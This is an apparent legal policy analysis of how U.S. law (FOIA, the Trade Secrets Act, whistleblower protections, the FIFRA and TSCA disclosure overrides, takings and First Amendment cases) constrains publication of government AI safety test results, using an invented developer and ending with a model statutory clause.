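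Alder's confidentiality clause allows disclosure that the law requires. A committee's subpoena would require disclosure, but a letter from its chair may not. An access agreement could avoid this problem by permitting disclosure to any committee with jurisdiction.

A committee that received the report could make parts of it public. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they reveal in legislative work, such as a hearing. CAISI could ask the committee to protect Alder's secrets but could not force it to.

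### Whistleblowers

CAISI's leaders might instead decide not to publish the report, while a scientist who worked on it is convinced that the public is in danger. Federal law generally forbids agencies from punishing employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe is evidence of lawbreaking or of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A test showing that a model due for release in two weeks can break into company networks could plausibly count as evidence of such a danger.

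The law makes two exceptions for public disclosures. One covers information that an executive order requires officials to keep secret for national defense or foreign affairs. The other covers any disclosure "specifically prohibited by law". The Supreme Court interpreted the second exception in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015).

Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal who guarded passenger flights against hijackers. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration briefed its marshals on an al Qaeda plot to hijack planes. A few days later it sent them a text message canceling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. A supervisor told MacLean that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. MacLean told a reporter, members of Congress complained, and the agency restored the missions within 24 hours. It fired him in 2006 after learning he was the source.

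The agency's regulations prohibited the disclosure, but the Court held by seven votes to two that a regulation is not a "law" under the whistleblower statute's exception. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same sentence but only "law" in the exception. If regulations counted, the Court reasoned, an agency could defeat the statute by writing a regulation against whistleblowing. The statute behind the regulations did not prohibit the disclosure either, because it only required the agency to prohibit disclosures that the agency decided would harm transportation security.

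The government had relied on the broader meaning of "law" in Chrysler, but the Court found that Congress had clearly meant something narrower in the whistleblower statute. A valid Commerce Department regulation could therefore authorize CAISI to publish business secrets, but neither a regulation against disclosure nor a promise in an access agreement could remove a whistleblower's protection, because neither is a statute.

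The Trade Secrets Act is a statute, however, and it prohibits disclosure directly. In *MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security* (2013), which the Supreme Court later affirmed, the Federal Circuit gave the Act as an example of a law that falls "squarely" within the exception. It cited a 1993 ruling by the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears appeals from federal employees. A CAISI scientist who gave Alder's training note to a reporter would therefore probably lose protection, even if the note revealed a serious danger. The scientist would have a better case for disclosing only the judgement, because the Act probably does not cover it. The case for disclosing only the score would fall between those two.

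A whistleblower could reasonably argue that the Act should not count at all. The Federal Circuit took its test from a 1978 Senate report, under which a law is specific enough only if it leaves no discretion, sets particular criteria or names particular types of material. FOIA's Exemption 3 has almost the same test, and in CNA the D.C. Circuit held that the Trade Secrets Act failed it. The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same statute. A whistleblower could use that conflict on appeal, but relying on it before calling a reporter would be risky. Whistleblower protection also prevents only punishment at work, so it would not stop prosecutors from bringing a case under the Act.

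The scientist would be much safer going to the Commerce Department's inspector general, who investigates misconduct within the department, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. According to the MSPB's *Prohibited Personnel Practice 8*, disclosures to either are protected even when the law prohibits making the information public. The inspector general could examine the whole test file and press CAISI to act, though neither office has to do what the scientist wants. MacLean had called his department's inspector general before he spoke to the reporter, and an agent told him nothing could be done.

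## Existing statutes that override business secrecy

In the invented case, CAISI could not safely publish Alder's score without Alder's consent or a FOIA request. Congress could remove that obstacle with an override statute, which authorizes or requires officials to publish information that would otherwise count as a business secret. It has passed several for other industries. The statutes on pesticides and industrial chemicals are the most useful comparisons because they open safety test results to the public but protect manufacturing methods.

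### Pesticides

A company must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it, which requires submitting safety data. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) generally forbids the EPA to publish trade secrets and confidential commercial information from these submissions. Congress added a large exception in 1978, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information*. Monsanto later challenged that exception, section 10(d), as a taking of its property.

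Under section 10(d)(1), information about the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance of any test or experiment" on a registered pesticide "shall be available for disclosure to the public". If a manufacturer's study finds that its weedkiller kills trout, the EPA can disclose that finding and the method behind it, even if the manufacturer has kept both secret and will lose sales. The rule applies no matter who ran the test, so it avoids the Exemption 4 dispute over whether the government obtained a result from a company or produced it.

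Three kinds of information stay secret: manufacturing and quality-control processes, the identity and amounts of deliberately added inert ingredients (those not meant to kill the pest, such as solvents), and methods of measuring those ingredients. The EPA may release even these if it first finds that disclosure is needed to protect people or the environment from "an unreasonable risk of injury".

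Before such a release, the EPA must give the company 30 days' notice, or at least ten if the danger to public health is imminent and substantial. The company can sue during that time. The judge must then consider how dangerous the pesticide is rather than how much the secret is worth, and can block any part of the release that isn't needed to protect against the risk.

Section 10(f) makes the Trade Secrets Act inapplicable to information the EPA obtains under FIFRA. In its place, Congress created a narrower crime that applies to employees who willfully disclose material they know FIFRA protects. An EPA scientist who releases the trout study therefore doesn't need a regulation authorizing the release.

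FIFRA would have limited value as a template for AI law because its exception to secrecy covers only a "registered or previously registered pesticide", so it doesn't allow disclosure of tests on a product still waiting for approval. An equivalent AI law would allow publication of test results only after a model's release.

Section 10(g) also forbids the EPA from knowingly giving a company's data to foreign or multinational pesticide makers. Anyone who wants to inspect the data must affirm that they won't pass it to such a company. The EPA therefore can't post a company's full studies online. The restriction covers only what companies submitted, so the EPA has more room to publish its own analysis. A rule like this would make little sense for a warning that an AI model is dangerous, because the warning is useful only if everyone can read it.

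### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) goes further than FIFRA because it covers some products that have not yet been sold. Section 14, as codified, forbids the EPA to disclose information that falls under Exemption 4 and has been properly claimed as confidential by a company, but this ban "does not prohibit the disclosure of" health and safety studies. TSCA defines these studies broadly enough to include the underlying data as well as the conclusions.

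The exception applies to chemicals already on the market and to new chemicals that a company must report to the EPA, generally at least 90 days before production starts. The EPA can therefore publish a study linking a chemical to cancer before anyone has bought the chemical. This is probably the closest that existing statutes come to a law on unreleased AI models.

The words "does not prohibit" allow the EPA to publish these studies on its own initiative but do not require it to. A separate paragraph bars the EPA from using Exemption 4 to refuse a FOIA request for information from them, so the EPA usually must release that information on request.

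The exception does not let the EPA reveal how a company makes or processes a chemical, or the proportions of the chemicals in a mixture. Applying that limit to a long study is contentious. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that advises chemical companies, criticizes the EPA's "reflexive practice of publishing full study reports" and argues that the practice depends on a misreading of section 14. Companies spend millions of dollars on the studies and want more protection for them. A similar dispute could arise over the transcripts in an AI test report.

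Under Section 14(d)(3), confidential information "shall be disclosed" if the EPA finds this necessary to protect health or the environment against an unreasonable risk, "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". This applies even to a secret manufacturing process. The EPA has to judge whether the risk is unreasonable and whether disclosure is necessary, but if it finds that both are true, it can't keep the information secret to spare the company a loss of sales.

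The company normally gets 15 days' notice of a disclosure like this, or none if the harm is imminent and substantial. If it sues to prevent the release, the EPA must wait for the court's ruling before making most kinds of disclosure, though the wording arguably allows a disclosure about risk to go ahead. Under FIFRA, by contrast, a lawsuit alone does not stop the release, so the company has to persuade a judge to intervene in time.

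Congress rewrote section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 2016 and made secrecy harder to claim. A company must state, among other things, that it has a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, a showing that FOIA's Exemption 4 has not required since Argus Leader. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies an extension, but claims for some categories, including manufacturing processes and customers' names, do not expire automatically.

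Two other parts of section 14 have no equivalent in FIFRA. If the EPA bans a chemical, it presumes that related information no longer deserves protection, and the manufacturer has 30 days to argue otherwise. The EPA must also share secrets privately with some people who need them. A doctor treating someone exposed to a chemical can learn what is in it after signing a confidentiality agreement, or before signing in an emergency.

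### Factory emissions and medical devices

The Clean Air Act has the simplest override. Under section 114(c), records the EPA obtains from polluters "shall be available to the public" unless a company shows that they would reveal "methods or processes entitled to protection as trade secrets". That exception does not cover emission data, so a factory cannot keep its emissions secret even if a competitor could use the figures to work out its manufacturing process. The EPA does not have to find that the emissions are dangerous or weigh the public's interest against the company's.

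However, under the EPA's regulation defining emission data, 40 C.F.R. § 2.301, information about equipment that a company intends to sell but has not yet marketed counts as emission data only as far as the EPA needs it for limited purposes, such as telling the public whether a source complies with a standard. An agency can use its definitions to narrow even a firm statutory rule, and products not yet on sale are an obvious candidate for such an exception.

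For medical devices, Congress required publication of a summary instead of the underlying file. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need the FDA's approval before sale. Section 520(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the FDA to release a "detailed summary of information respecting the safety and effectiveness" of the device when it approves or denies an application or withdraws an earlier approval. The summary must cover any adverse effects on health but excludes trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

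The FDA must publish a summary of the evidence even when it denies a device application, so it may have to release adverse evidence about a device that never reaches the market. But the duty applies only if the FDA issues a formal order, so a company can avoid the summary by withdrawing its application first.

### Secret unless an official decides otherwise

Congress has also written clauses that make secrecy the default but let a senior official lift it. Two of them could apply to AI test data.

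The Defense Production Act gives the president broad powers over industry for national defense, including the power under section 705 to demand information from companies and inspect their property. Under section 705(d), the government may not publish this information if the president considers it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. The exception is when the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The company doesn't have to show that the information is commercial or has been kept private. An official who willfully breaks the rule can go to prison for up to a year.

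Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act would govern AI test data if the government used section 705 to collect it. President Biden relied on the Act in his 2023 executive order on AI, which told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. If a president revived the requirement, a developer would only have to request confidentiality to protect its results. A compulsory government test might also count as an inspection of the developer's property, which would bring CAISI's own scores under section 705(d), but this reading is untested. Section 705 expires unless Congress renews it.

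The Export Control Reform Act has a similar clause, 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h). It requires the government to withhold information it obtains in connection with export licensing, reporting requirements or enforcement, unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that release is "in the national interest". The 1981 Justice Department opinion on Commerce Department records described an earlier version of this rule.

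The export clause could be more restrictive than Exemption 4. It expressly covers license determinations and information pertaining to them, much of which officials write themselves. If Commerce's export bureau asked CAISI to test a model before deciding whether its developer could offer it abroad, the clause would probably cover CAISI's score, although Exemption 4 would probably not cover the same score from a voluntary test. For the same reason, the clause may cover records of the Commerce Department's decision in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to two models.

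Neither clause applies to an ordinary test under an access agreement, because the government hasn't used either statute to get the results. The secrecy rule that officials must follow depends on which power they choose to use.

Both clauses would let a willing official publish almost anything, including a training method, because neither requires any information to stay secret in every case. But neither requires anyone to consider publication or explain a refusal, so they do little for the public if the official prefers not to publish. The export statute does let a congressional committee with jurisdiction obtain the information if its chair or senior minority member requests it. The committee may disclose confidential submissions only if the full committee decides that withholding them is contrary to the national interest.

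### The FDA's refusal letters

Since 2025, without a new statute, the FDA has published adverse findings about drugs that are not on the market. When it decides it can't approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the problems and may recommend solutions. The FDA long treated these letters as confidential, at least until it approved the drug.

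Companies could describe the FDA's letters refusing approval however they liked. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases in 2015. The releases mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons for refusal. Alder could be just as selective in its safety report.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about products that it had since approved. In September it released 89 more about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. The letters name the companies. One concerned Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Capricor complained that the FDA had given it no notice and had misinterpreted its data, according to Fierce Biotech.

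FDA staff black out trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details. Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) reports that they often redact manufacturing processes heavily but leave more of the clinical and statistical criticism visible. The agency drew this line itself, but it roughly matches the one Congress drew for pesticides and chemicals.

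### Whether the FDA had the authority

On its *Complete Response Letters* database page, FDA cites FOIA, section 505(l) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and its own disclosure regulations as its authority. It cites the Trade Secrets Act as a reason for the redactions. Its position is therefore that the remaining text is not secret, so it doesn't need power to override secrecy.

Section 505(l) supports only some of the releases. It makes safety and effectiveness data available on request if, for example, the company has abandoned its application, or the FDA has found the application not approvable and all appeals are over. This helps justify releases about withdrawn applications, but much less so when a company has just received a letter and plans to fix the problems and apply again.

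The regulations are a bigger problem for the FDA. Under 21 C.F.R. § 314.430, the agency will not reveal even "the existence of" an unapproved application unless someone has already made it public, as FDA Law Blog's *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow* points out. Even then, the regulation withholds the application's data until approval, though the commissioner may release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data for public consideration of a specific pending issue. The consumer group CSPI (2026) notes that the FDA used to say it would have to change its regulations before releasing the letters. The law firm Arnold & Porter objected within days of the September release, in *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025).

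On April 20, 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition with the FDA for an unnamed drug company. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) summarizes the petition's findings. Of 127 published letters about unapproved products, at least 36 revealed previously undisclosed applications. In almost half of the letters, the FDA had not redacted the substance of the deficiencies. The company argued that the releases violated FOIA, the Trade Secrets Act and the FDA's regulations, and that the agency had changed its policy without an adequate explanation. It also argued that releasing a trade secret would be an unconstitutional taking, but did not specifically accuse the FDA of releasing one.

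The FDA had argued that publishing the letters would help other companies avoid "blind alleys and common missteps". The petitioner replied that competitors would then benefit from lessons that had taken the applicant months of work to learn. That is a reasonable objection to publishing a detailed account of what went wrong in a trial, but it would be a much weaker objection to publishing an AI model's hacking score.

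BioSpace reported that the company wanted the FDA to stop publishing the letters, or at least to give applicants notice and ten days to object. The FDA already gives notice when someone files a FOIA request for confidential records, but it was publishing these letters on its own initiative, so the companies had the same gap in protection as Alder.

The objection about the 36 undisclosed applications seems strong, because agencies generally have to follow their own regulations until they change them. The wider claim that every release was unlawful is weaker, because much of a refusal letter is the government's own analysis, and careful redaction could remove what came from the company. No court had settled either question when the petition arrived, and Dickos and Butler had not yet seen the wave of lawsuits they expected.

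The FDA paused its releases of complete response letters in April but did not confirm the pause until July. Days later it resumed, releasing 16 letters according to BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026), or 14 according to Fierce Biotech. In October the agency restated its commitment to transparency in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026). By November 12 the releases seemed to have stopped again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, Fierce Pharma, 2026).

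Meanwhile the FDA sought a clearer legal basis for disclosure. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the agency planned to propose a rule in October 2026 that would stop treating the mere existence of an application as confidential. The FDA also asked Congress for express authority to disclose some of the information in the letters, one of 27 requests listed in FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals* (2026). Neither step proves that the earlier releases were unlawful, but the FDA would have had less reason to take them if it had been sure of its existing authority.

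CAISI would have one legal advantage over the FDA, since no published NIST regulation commits it to concealing the existence of an unreleased model, though an access agreement might. The FDA has a greater practical advantage, because a drug company must apply to it to sell a drug in the United States, even if the company dislikes publicity, whereas an AI developer can stop giving CAISI its models.

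### How the designs compare

| Design | What it opens | Trigger | Official discretion | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFRA § 10(d) | Tests of registered pesticides | Registration | Little over test results; EPA decides whether a risk justifies releasing more | Manufacturing processes and inert ingredients, unless the risk is unreasonable |
| TSCA § 14 | Health and safety studies, including some on unsold chemicals | Submission of a study | EPA may publish unprompted, but can't use Exemption 4 to refuse a request | Manufacturing processes and mixture proportions, unless the risk is unreasonable |
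| Clean Air Act § 114(c) | Emission data | EPA obtains the data | Almost none, apart from defining emission data | Secret methods and processes |
| Device summaries | Summary of safety and effectiveness evidence | Order approving, denying or withdrawing approval | FDA decides how much detail to include | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information |
| Defense Production Act § 705(d) | Any information obtained under § 705 | Presidential finding on national defense | Nearly complete | Everything until the finding, then nothing |
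| Export Control Reform Act | Licensing, reporting and enforcement information | Commerce Secretary's finding on the national interest | Nearly complete | Everything until the finding, then nothing |
| FDA refusal letters | Reasons for refusing a drug | FDA's decision to publish | Nearly complete | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information |

Whether publication lasts probably depends most on how much discretion the agency has. The FDA began releasing letters about unapproved drugs under Commissioner Marty Makary, who championed the policy, and paused the releases at least once within a year. A statute has required the EPA to make pesticide tests available since 1978, and a new administrator can't repeal it.

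For a warning about an AI model, the event that triggers disclosure is almost as important. A rule like FIFRA's would apply only after the public could already use the model. Congress has been willing to open safety evidence earlier, before a company makes the product under TSCA and when the government refuses to allow it on the market under the device law. The agencies that administer those two laws can also restrict the product itself, which CAISI cannot do.

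## When an override would require compensation

Congress can make it lawful to publish a business secret, but it may have to pay the owner. Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation". For AI test results, compensation depends on whether a developer's secret is property and whether publishing it takes that property.

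The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), in which Monsanto challenged FIFRA's rule opening pesticide safety data to the public. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data and had guarded them closely.

### Why a secret can be property

The Constitution protects property without defining it, so courts look to other law, usually state law. Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters, treated trade secrets as property. The Court found this sensible because an owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and it passes to the trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. It held that the Takings Clause protects a secret that state law recognizes as property. But an owner who tells the secret to someone with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right.

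Publication destroys the right too, because a trade secret's value as property comes from excluding competitors. The EPA argued that FIFRA had displaced Missouri's property law. The Court replied that the Takings Clause would have "lost all vitality" if Congress could do that.

Publishing a secret is not always a taking. When the government restricts property without physically seizing it, courts generally apply the test from Penn Central v. New York City (1978). They consider the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how far it upset the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, meaning what the owner could fairly count on when it invested. In Monsanto, those expectations decided the case.

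### The three periods in Monsanto

What Monsanto could expect depended on when it had submitted its data.

| Date of submission | Law in force | Taking if the EPA published? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | FIFRA was silent on safety data; the Trade Secrets Act punished unauthorized disclosure | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | FIFRA barred the EPA from publishing trade secrets that the company had marked | Possibly |
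| After September 30, 1978 | FIFRA opened safety data to the public | No |

In the last period, Monsanto knew the terms and kept submitting data because it wanted to sell pesticides in the United States. It could have kept its data secret by selling only abroad. The Court held that a voluntary submission in exchange for the economic advantages of registration "can hardly be called a taking", provided the company knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

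The ruling on the earliest period is more surprising, because no law then authorized the EPA to publish the data. The Court held that the Trade Secrets Act did not guarantee confidentiality. It reasoned that, without an express promise of confidentiality, a company in a heavily regulated industry of great public concern had to expect that the government might one day disclose the data.

Justice O'Connor dissented on this point because she saw no reason why a criminal statute should create a weaker expectation than the 1972 law, which set no penalty for most disclosures. The majority seemed to think that a promise counted only if it appeared near the pesticide provisions in the U.S. Code. Her objection is persuasive, but the majority's view is the law, so an AI developer that can point only to the Trade Secrets Act has a weak claim to compensation.

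Between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto had an express promise of confidentiality, which it had lacked before. If the EPA now published trade secrets submitted in those years, it would upset an expectation that the government had created. Monsanto would still have to show that the data were trade secrets under Missouri law and that it had marked them as such when it submitted them.

### Payment instead of an injunction

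The trial judge had barred the EPA from applying the disclosure rule. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that order because the Tucker Act lets owners claim compensation from the United States after a taking. When that remedy is available, a court cannot block a taking for public use that Congress has authorized. The Court also left it to Congress to decide how much disclosure the public needs, and noted that disclosure lets outsiders check the EPA's decisions.

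If Congress passed a similar law for AI, a developer could probably not use the Takings Clause to keep a secret, only to seek compensation afterwards.

The Court said in a footnote that when a company loses sales because publication reveals its product's harmful side effects, the loss is not the taking of a trade secret, because the product is worth less to customers. Suppose CAISI publishes a study by Alder, the invented developer. Rivals copy a technique from it, which costs Alder $30 million. Hospitals cancel $50 million of orders after reading that the model helps beginners work with dangerous viruses. Alder could claim at most the $30 million.

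### A promise in 2026 and a statute in 2027

Suppose Alder gives CAISI a model and an unpublished biology study in September 2026, and CAISI promises in a memorandum to keep both confidential. On July 1, 2027, Congress passes a statute that requires CAISI to publish every safety study it holds once the related model is on sale. Alder submits a second model and study in February 2028.

Alder would have almost no claim over the second study, because it knew the rule when it submitted it. If testing were still voluntary, the government's position would be even stronger than in Monsanto, since Alder could have sold its model without dealing with CAISI.

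The 2026 study looks more like Monsanto's data from 1972 to 1978, but the promise to Alder came from agency officials rather than Congress. The Court did not hold that only a statute can create a reasonable expectation, so a written promise from CAISI might be enough. That argument would be much weaker if the memorandum disclaimed any legal obligation.

Alder's memorandum also allows any disclosure that the law requires. The government would argue that the 2027 statute is such a law and that Alder had accepted this risk. Alder would reply that the exception covers only laws already in force, such as FOIA. It could also point out that the Court protected pesticide companies that had relied on Congress's 1972 promise, even though Congress had always been free to repeal it. But that promise had no exception for disclosures required by law, so the wording of the real access agreements could decide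 whether developers have a claim.

The relevant promise is the one in force when the company submits its material. In 1975 Congress tried to extend its pesticide promise back to data submitted since January 1970, but the Court disregarded the extension because it could not have affected what companies expected when they submitted that data. If OpenAI gave CAISI confidential documents in 2024, OpenAI's claim would depend mainly on its 2024 memorandum, unless OpenAI gave up rights when the two sides renegotiated.

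If CAISI had promised Alder nothing in 2026, Alder would be in the position of a pesticide company before 1972. Its argument would be somewhat better than Monsanto's, because the Court relied on the pesticide industry's long history of regulation, and the government has never required a general license to release an AI model.

### When advance notice was not enough

In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Boston, declined to read Monsanto to mean that a government never has to pay if it announces its disclosure rule in advance. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients, other than tobacco, water and reconstituted tobacco sheet, in order of amount. According to vLex's *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*, the state could publish these lists whenever doing so "could reduce risks to public health".

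A panel of the court ruled for the state, but the full court reversed that decision and held the law invalid (Wolf and Barzilay, 2003, *Court Rejects State Law Compelling Ingredient Disclosure*). Only three judges took part, and they split three ways (Holland & Knight, 2004). Judges Torruella and Lipez applied the same three-part test but disagreed on the result, and Judge Selya cast the second vote against the law in a separate opinion. The decision is therefore a weaker precedent than Monsanto.

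The cases differ mainly in what the companies received. A pesticide company got permission to sell a product it could not otherwise legally sell, and for a new active ingredient it also got ten years in which the EPA could not use its data to approve a rival's product. Massachusetts offered no substantial benefit in return, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002). It required the companies to hand over their secrets to keep selling a legal product.

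The two laws also covered different information. FIFRA mainly allows disclosure of test results, while the Massachusetts law let the state publish lists that were close to recipes for a speculative health benefit. A law requiring disclosure of AI hazard test results would resemble FIFRA, but one that let officials publish training methods whenever that might improve safety would be more like the Massachusetts law.

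The tobacco companies also won an injunction. Monsanto could not get one because it could seek compensation later under the Tucker Act. That reason did not apply in the same way to the tobacco companies, which were suing a state, because the Act covers only claims against the United States.

### What Horne changed

The Supreme Court returned to the idea of a voluntary exchange in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015). A Depression-era program meant to keep raisin prices up required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year and 30% in the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the value of the missing raisins plus a penalty.

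The government argued that growers accepted this condition by choosing to sell raisins, much as Monsanto had accepted disclosure by choosing to sell pesticides. Eight justices disagreed and found a taking. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that selling produce across state lines is not a special benefit that the government can withhold until people waive their constitutional rights. He distinguished Monsanto because the companies there had received a license to sell dangerous chemicals, whereas raisins are a healthy food.

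Horne therefore makes it harder to argue that a company gives up its secrets just by entering a market. If Congress required every AI developer to publish its training method as a condition of doing business, developers would compare themselves to the Hornes. The government would answer that Horne concerned the physical seizure of goods, which courts judge by a stricter rule than the Penn Central test.

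The Court also left room for safety disclosure by describing Monsanto as a case about making sellers of hazardous substances disclose information about the hazards. A model that can break into company networks is easier to compare to a pesticide than to a raisin, and its hacking results describe the hazard directly. The comparison would be less convincing for an ordinary chatbot, or for a training method that reveals little about danger.

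### Oregon's drug price law

Two lawsuits within the Ninth Circuit now test how much of the reasoning in *Monsanto* applies outside pesticides. In 2018 Oregon began requiring drugmakers to file a report when the price of a drug that costs at least $100 a month rises by 10% or more in a year. The report must include costs, revenue, profit and the reasons for the increase. The state posts the reports online but leaves out trade secrets unless it decides that the public interest requires disclosure.

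The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, argued that every use of this public-interest exception would be a taking. A trial judge agreed in 2024, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon had never used the exception, although companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023. PhRMA therefore had no particular disclosure to challenge and had to show that the exception was invalid in general.

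PhRMA wanted the court to treat the loss of a trade secret as an automatic taking because publication destroys the secret's value. The court instead applied the Penn Central test, partly because the Supreme Court had done so in Monsanto, and held that none of the three factors supported PhRMA. Judge Bea, who dissented on free speech, agreed with the majority on the takings claim. Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy. The government could make a similar argument based on the words "authorized by law" in the Trade Secrets Act.

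In its request for Supreme Court review, PhRMA (2026) says the ruling means drugmakers can never bring takings claims over their trade secrets. That seems too broad, since the Ninth Circuit also wrote that whether any individual disclosure is a taking depends on its facts. But according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, one of the questions PhRMA has put to the justices is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack protected expectations. The case has a new name because Oregon has a new official in charge.

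On June 22, 2026, the Court asked the federal government for its views, which often means the justices are interested in a case. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, cites an estimate that the Court hears 70–75% of cases in which it makes this request. Morgan's organization, the Washington Legal Foundation, opposes the law. SCOTUSblog lists the petition as pending, so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands for now, but basing an AI disclosure law on it alone would be risky.

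The AI developer xAI filed a brief in the case in March 2026, according to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25-1018* (2026). In Morgan's summary, xAI warned that if Oregon's law is valid, governments could demand any information they think consumers might find interesting.

### xAI's challenge in California

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including sources, amounts and whether the data contain personal information. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, claiming that the law takes its trade secrets and unconstitutionally compels it to speak.

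On March 4, 2026, Judge Bernal refused to temporarily block the law, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he accepted that xAI faced a real enough threat of enforcement to sue, but found its takings claim too abstract. xAI had to show that the information it would need to publish qualified as a trade secret. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published summaries, which made it harder for xAI to argue that it could not comply without revealing secrets.

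xAI has a better argument about timing. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* points out that the law covers systems released before California passed it, whose developers had no notice. Under Monsanto, a lack of notice does not prove a taking, because the pesticide companies had no notice before 1972 either. But it removes the government's simplest answer, which is that the company knew the terms.

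xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the refusal on November 18, 2026. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Its ruling may show how specific a developer has to be about its secrets. It will say less about CAISI's own findings, because AB 2013 makes the developer publish information about its own data.

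### Whether a score belongs to the developer

Monsanto had paid for and conducted the tests whose results it wanted to protect. CAISI runs its own tests, so a developer would first have to show that it owns the scores. The Exemption 4 cases about government findings do not settle this, because they interpret FOIA, not property law. Still, a company would struggle to claim a property right in a fact that it neither discovered nor used in its business.

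A developer could argue, as it might under Exemption 4, that the score reveals a secret about its model. Its case would be stronger if the access agreement gave it ownership of the results. Without such a clause, the argument would probably succeed only if a report revealed something the developer already kept secret, such as an unusual design that explained the score.

Under Monsanto's footnote about harmful side effects, even a developer that owned the score could not claim compensation for customers who left because CAISI found its model dangerous. It would need to prove a separate loss, such as a rival using the score to improve its own model, which would rarely happen.

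If a statute made public only the government's own scores and judgements, the government would therefore probably owe little or nothing in compensation, even for models tested under earlier promises of confidentiality. The risk of owing compensation is much greater if the statute also discloses training methods and other secrets that developers supplied.

### When the government is the speaker

Developers might also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. If CAISI publishes its own score under its own name, the developer does not have to say anything. The Supreme Court has held that the Free Speech Clause restricts the regulation of private speech and does not restrict the government's own speech. A developer could still dispute the score or publish its own tests.

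A law that requires developers to send CAISI information is different, because writing a report is speech even if only the government publishes it. When the Oregon law faced a compelled-speech objection, the Ninth Circuit majority treated the drug reports as commercial speech and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial government interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. Judge Bea thought that companies' explanations of their pricing strategy were not commercial speech, and that requiring them should have to pass a much stricter test.

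The majority noted that courts have repeatedly preferred laws under which the state publishes information to laws that make a company convey it. It cited the court's own 2023 decision about the weedkiller glyphosate. California could not require a cancer warning that the manufacturers disputed, but the court suggested that the state could post information about the chemical on its own website.

Congress would run into the same problem if it made Alder print CAISI's judgement on its product page. Courts are more tolerant of compelled statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial. A score of 64 out of 100 on a named test might qualify, but "this model is dangerous" probably would not if Alder disagreed. CAISI could publish either statement itself without compelling Alder to say anything.

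## How a statute could authorize publication of AI test results

Congress would face the fewest constitutional problems if it told CAISI to publish its own findings about models it receives in the future. The government would be speaking for itself and would probably owe developers no compensation. Such a law could fit on one page, but the main federal bills take different approaches.

### A model clause

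This version uses plain words and would cover tests like the one on Alder's invented model:

> 1. CAISI must publish its findings about every advanced model it tests, naming the model and its developer. Findings are scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, failures of safeguards, and CAISI's judgement of whether the model has passed a danger threshold.
> 2. CAISI must not publish a model's nonpublic weights, architecture or training methods, or attack details that a reader could use.
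> 3. CAISI must publish on the day the developer releases the model, or when the notice period in paragraph 4 ends if that is later. If the model is still unreleased 180 days after CAISI finishes its report, CAISI must publish then. It may publish earlier, on one day's notice, if its director finds in writing that waiting would seriously endanger the public.
> 4. CAISI must send the developer a draft when it finishes its report. The developer has five working days to point out anything that paragraph 2 protects. CAISI must answer within two working days, and the notice period ends three working days after its answer.
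> 5. Publication under this section is authorized by law for the purposes of 18 U.S.C. § 1905. No agreement, including one under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, may prevent or delay it.
> 6. Material that paragraph 2 protects is exempt from disclosure under 5 U.S.C. § 552(b)(3). CAISI's findings are also exempt until their publication is due.
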